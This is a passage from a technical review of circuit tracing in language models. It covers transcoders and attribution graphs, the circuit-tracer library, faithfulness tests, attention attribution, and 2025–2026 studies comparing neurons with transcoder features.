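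CLTs shorten paths mainly by merging repeated steps. In many models, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, and normalisation divides by its length. Information from an early layer therefore fades unless later layers write it again. On the Copenhagen prompt, the PLT graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph replaces them with features in the first layer that write to all the later layers. This makes the graph much easier to read, and a single missing feature in the chain no longer breaks the trace.

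The merging can also hide real computation. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers. None of this appears in the CLT graph. If the original model also works this way, the CLT reaches the right output through different steps. Lindsey and colleagues described this risk in their crosscoder work. A shorter path or a higher replacement score cannot rule it out, because both are computed from the replacement model, not the original.

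### Testing the graphs against the model

To test the graphs more broadly than the case studies had, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the resulting changes in later features in the original model. These changes had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predicted influence, so features with higher predicted influence tended to have larger effects in the original model.

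Part of this agreement may come from how the experiment works. To switch off a CLT feature, the researchers subtract what it writes over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed. With attention frozen as well, the direct effect on a later feature at the end of the range follows from the same weights that define the edge, so the experiment could hardly contradict the edge. Indirect effects are the real test, such as when one feature excites a second, which then excites a third.

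The team also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), though the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over many layers, the directions gradually diverged, and the size of the replacement model's changes could become very inaccurate. The researchers suspect this happens because the normalisation factors are frozen and no longer hold back a growing perturbation. PLTs gave broadly similar results.

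Larger CLTs reconstructed activations better and produced more complete graphs, but they were no more faithful by this test and, if anything, were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Better reconstruction alone therefore does not show that a CLT is closer to the model's own mechanism. The case-study experiments are more encouraging but coarser, because the team usually changed several features at once, often by more than their normal activation, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

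### What the graphs leave out

As in the work of Dunefsky and colleagues, the graphs treat attention as frozen, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does. In one example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show that a head probably attended to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt", a pattern that researchers had explained in small attention-only models. The omission is more serious for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because a feature marks option B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this made their graphs essentially useless, and later work has tried to add attention to the graphs.

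Error nodes can also hide most of a computation. The researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing code with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. A CLT is likely to reconstruct such text badly because the training data contains little like it.

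The graphs also don't show inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be part of the explanation. Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport partly because its "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found this only by comparing the prompt with one about the invented "Michael Batkin", which turned those features on. Without a suitable second prompt, they would have had to guess which of millions of inactive features to examine.

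Finally, the diagrams depend on researchers grouping similar features by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the team treats them as one because only the word's initial D matters there. Automatic clustering did not work well enough to replace this judgement. Features can also be narrower than their labels. On twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active every time, and features became more specific as the CLT grew. Labels can also be wrong. Going by example texts alone, the researchers had thought a feature for "6 plus 9" represented sums ending in 5. They could correct this by plotting all 10,000 sums, but that check is not available for a feature such as "harmful request".

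## Open-source circuit tracing and later tests, May 2025 to late 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic could not trace Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the company had released neither the model's weights nor its CLT. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that makes attribution graphs for open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library through the Anthropic Fellows program. Decode Research added circuit-tracer to Neuronpedia, its website for exploring features. EleutherAI independently released Attribute, a library that computes the same kind of graph.

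### Circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe four steps:

1. **Loading.** The user names a model and a set of transcoders, and the library combines them into a replacement model. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so their decoders stay on disk until the library needs them.
2. **Attribution.** The user supplies one prompt. For each node, a single backward pass gives the exact direct contribution of every earlier node.
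3. **Annotation.** The user chooses how much of the graph to prune, reads the texts that activate each remaining feature, and groups similar features.
4. **Intervention.** The user sets chosen features to new values and sees how the model's predictions change.

Earlier open-source software of this kind had handled models with up to 2 billion parameters, and circuit-tracer raised the limit to 14 billion. Only PLTs were available for the largest models, which were from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. CLTs were available only for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. On Neuronpedia, users can make graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B in a web browser, with feature labels written by a language model.

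Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which gave "Austin" a probability of 44% before the intervention. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4, and they took California features from a prompt about Oakland and set them to ten times their original value. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. Changes this large show that the features can control the answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features contribute at their normal strength.

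### Replications on small models

Later in 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire reviewed their findings from the new tools. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though error nodes often blocked the trace. Gemma 2 2B's graph for the Dallas question has both the route through Texas and shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. Both routes favour the answer "Austin", so we cannot tell from a correct answer how much each contributed.

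Goodfire used a CLT to re-examine the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One feature is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger endings and suppresses smaller ones. Other features promote large endings whatever the starting year. Another promotes even endings after odd starting years, which has no obvious use in the task. These findings differ from the earlier account by Hanna, Liu and Variengien, partly because many of the features respond to a narrow range of years. Training for sparsity encourages narrow features, so the findings may reflect the transcoder as much as the model.

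Addition raises the same doubt. Work by Kantamneni and colleagues suggests that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain lookup features, such as Haiku's feature for "6 plus 9". Lindsey and colleagues describe this as transcoders "shattering" a geometric structure. Transcoders are trained to reproduce the MLP outputs, not to preserve how the representations of different numbers relate to one another. A transcoder can therefore match the model on many individual sums without revealing a general rule for addition.

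Comparing graphs from many prompts can recover some of what a single graph misses. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a language model extracts facts from conversations, decides whether to add, update or delete stored facts, and later answers questions from them. They made 200 graphs for each of these operations in Qwen3 models of four sizes and looked for features that recurred. They then switched off the top ten on new examples. In the smallest model, switching off the features for the add-or-delete decision changed the probability of the model's choice by 26 percentage points more than switching off random features did. For extracting facts and answering questions, they found a clear effect in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smallest. Because attention was frozen, these results cover only computation that runs through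 the MLP layers.

### Skip transcoders reassessed, and the cost of CLTs

Anthropic had compared CLTs with PLTs at equal training compute. Lindsey and colleagues compared them on GPT-2 small at roughly equal parameter counts, which gave the PLTs four times as many features. On 260 prompts, the CLTs had higher replacement scores at the sparsity levels researchers want for circuit tracing, but the PLTs were not dramatically worse.

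The team, which included Shabalin, also used skip transcoders in attribution graphs. Skip transcoders had a lower reconstruction error than plain PLTs at the same L0, but on GPT-2 small this did not improve replacement scores. The linear path transmits everything in its input, including errors from earlier layers. All of the path's output can reduce reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier features can raise the replacement score. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders kept some advantage over plain PLTs but did worse than CLTs.

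Fine-tuning a set of skip transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's did not help either. The divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning that the graphs explained slightly less.

However, CLTs need many more weights than per-layer transcoders, because the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. A 16-layer model needs 136 of them instead of 16. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library that splits a CLT's features across several GPUs. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. The CLT's decoders alone have about 18 billion weights, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.2 1B itself.

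Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's recorded activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. An academic group can afford this for a model of this size, but Draye and colleagues still list training cost as a limitation. They also found that training directly for a high replacement score gave unstable results.

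### Adding attention to the graph

Frozen attention had made Anthropic's graphs nearly useless on many prompts, including multiple-choice questions. In 2025, Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to the attention scores themselves. A head's raw score, before it rescales its scores to add up to 1, depends on the residual stream at the current token t and at an earlier token s. If a sparse dictionary describes both vectors as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features (leaving out errors and constants):

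raw score(t, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ(t) × zⱼ(s) × (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ)

Together, the two features increase the head's attention to the earlier token if the term is positive and reduce it if the term is negative. The features come from an SAE or a crosscoder, not a transcoder, because the dictionary has to describe the residual stream.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic used features of this kind to study 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48% when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. Harm-detection features at the correct option and a refusal feature at the current token together reduced the relevant heads' attention to that option. Setting that refusal feature alone to a negative value raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers described this work as preliminary, but it addresses the part of multiple-choice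 answering that was missing from the original graphs.

A separate proposal replaces transcoders with sparse mixtures of linear transforms. Each active unit applies its own matrix to the input, whereas a transcoder feature can only scale a fixed output vector.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

Researchers had turned to sparse dictionaries because neurons seemed too polysemantic to serve as nodes in a circuit. But in simple MLP layers, the direct connection between two neurons has a fixed weight, as does the one between two transcoder features. Neurons also need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. They make good nodes if each behaviour depends on only a few of them and researchers can interpret those few.

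Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoders, but they had tested neurons only after setting weak activations to zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons had not been tested fairly. They noted that other comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, in which the second weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together.

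They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the units by attribution, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set all others to their average values. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than similarly performing circuits of MLP output dimensions, though somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

A better attribution method closed the remaining gap. It freezes attention and normalisation, as attribution graphs do, and treats each neuron's nonlinearity as a fixed scaling factor. In Llama's "gated" MLP layers, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. An ordinary gradient counts their contribution twice, so the method halves it. With this method, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. The model has about 459,000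 neurons at each token position.

The team also traced the Dallas prompt and found 257 neurons with high attributions. They picked out by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic found with a CLT in a different model. Changing the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". The labels fit the neurons less closely than the grouping suggests, since one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston and one "say Austin" neuron to words ending in "un". Selecting neurons by hand also made it easier to find the expected groups. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They had compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders.

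### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski made the direct comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They were questioning methods they had helped build, since Shabalin had co-invented skip transcoders and Piotrowski had co-developed circuit-tracer. They had noticed that graphs made with PLTs and graphs made with neurons often contained nearly the same nodes.

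To compare the weights, Shabalin and Piotrowski needed a single encoder vector for each neuron in a gated MLP layer. At high values, a neuron's activation is close to g × u, where g and u are the two numbers it multiplies. This product is large and positive when g + u is large, and large and negative when u − g is large. They therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for positive and one for negative activations, each with its own encoder vector. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron.

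They examined 13 public PLT sets for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up from 6% of the dictionary in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model. These features accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations because they were active more than ten times as often as other features. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes for every transcoder set except one, where they made up about 38%. They were much rarer in early layers.

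The copying could mean that neurons are good units, or only that they are easy for transcoders to find. As one test, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, starting each from different random weights, and looked for features that closely matched in both runs.

| Features per transcoder | Found in both runs | Neuron features among them | Other features among them |
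|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

Most features had no match in the other run. At 256,000 features, the matched ones accounted for only a fifth of all activations. This is a serious problem for circuit tracing, because retraining a transcoder could produce a graph with different nodes for the same behaviour. The matched features were mostly neuron features at every width except the largest. But the number of matched non-neuron features grew fivefold from the narrowest transcoder to the widest, so neurons do not explain everything that transcoders learn reliably. Many non-neuron features also recurred in JumpReLU transcoders, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study what they were.

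Another test compared the Jacobians of an MLP layer and its transcoder. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, here at one token. Each active transcoder feature contributes its decoder vector times its encoder vector to the transcoder's Jacobian. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. A low value is expected, because a transcoder with few active features can match only part of the layer's Jacobian. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. These other features help reproduce the layer's output but capture little of how it responds to changes in the input. The test covers only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not repeat it with larger interventions.

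Part of the difference comes from training. In TopK transcoders, many of the features that did not copy a neuron had barely moved from their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder vectors near neuron directions, 92% of features remained similar to a neuron, up from 11%, and training reached the same loss faster. The training loss is therefore little help in deciding whether a feature should resemble a neuron.

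### Where transcoders still do better

Transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs much more accurately than a small set of strongly active neurons does. But with a trained linear correction, a replacement model built from those neurons matched the original model's predictions more closely than one built from transcoders. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

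Neurons detect narrow concepts poorly. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase in 76% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. They found neurons about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but harder over their full range. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons are active in one layer. Transcoder features each combine two to four neurons and respond more specifically to red.

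On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Using all the neurons gives a perfect score because nothing is left out, but the resulting graph is far too large to read.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns PLTs. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran one preliminary test on two CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They took this as a sign that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the model. The result does not settle the matter, because a feature that combines the work of several layers would not be expected to match a neuron in just one of them.

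In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata of Goodfire proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and could study networks directly without first training a second model. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *MIT Technology Review*, as cited in *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

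Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then studied neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, another model could tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy, though random texts are an easy comparison. Some neurons were polysemantic. Three of the five researchers, Tigges, McGrath and Lewis, had also worked on the joint review of 2025.

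Two of the groups that had developed transcoders changed their aims during this period. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly tied to making advanced AI go well. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long focused mainly on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had given more priority to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey gave two pressing reasons. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor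 from their text alone, and investigating recent incidents of unwanted behaviour requires finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
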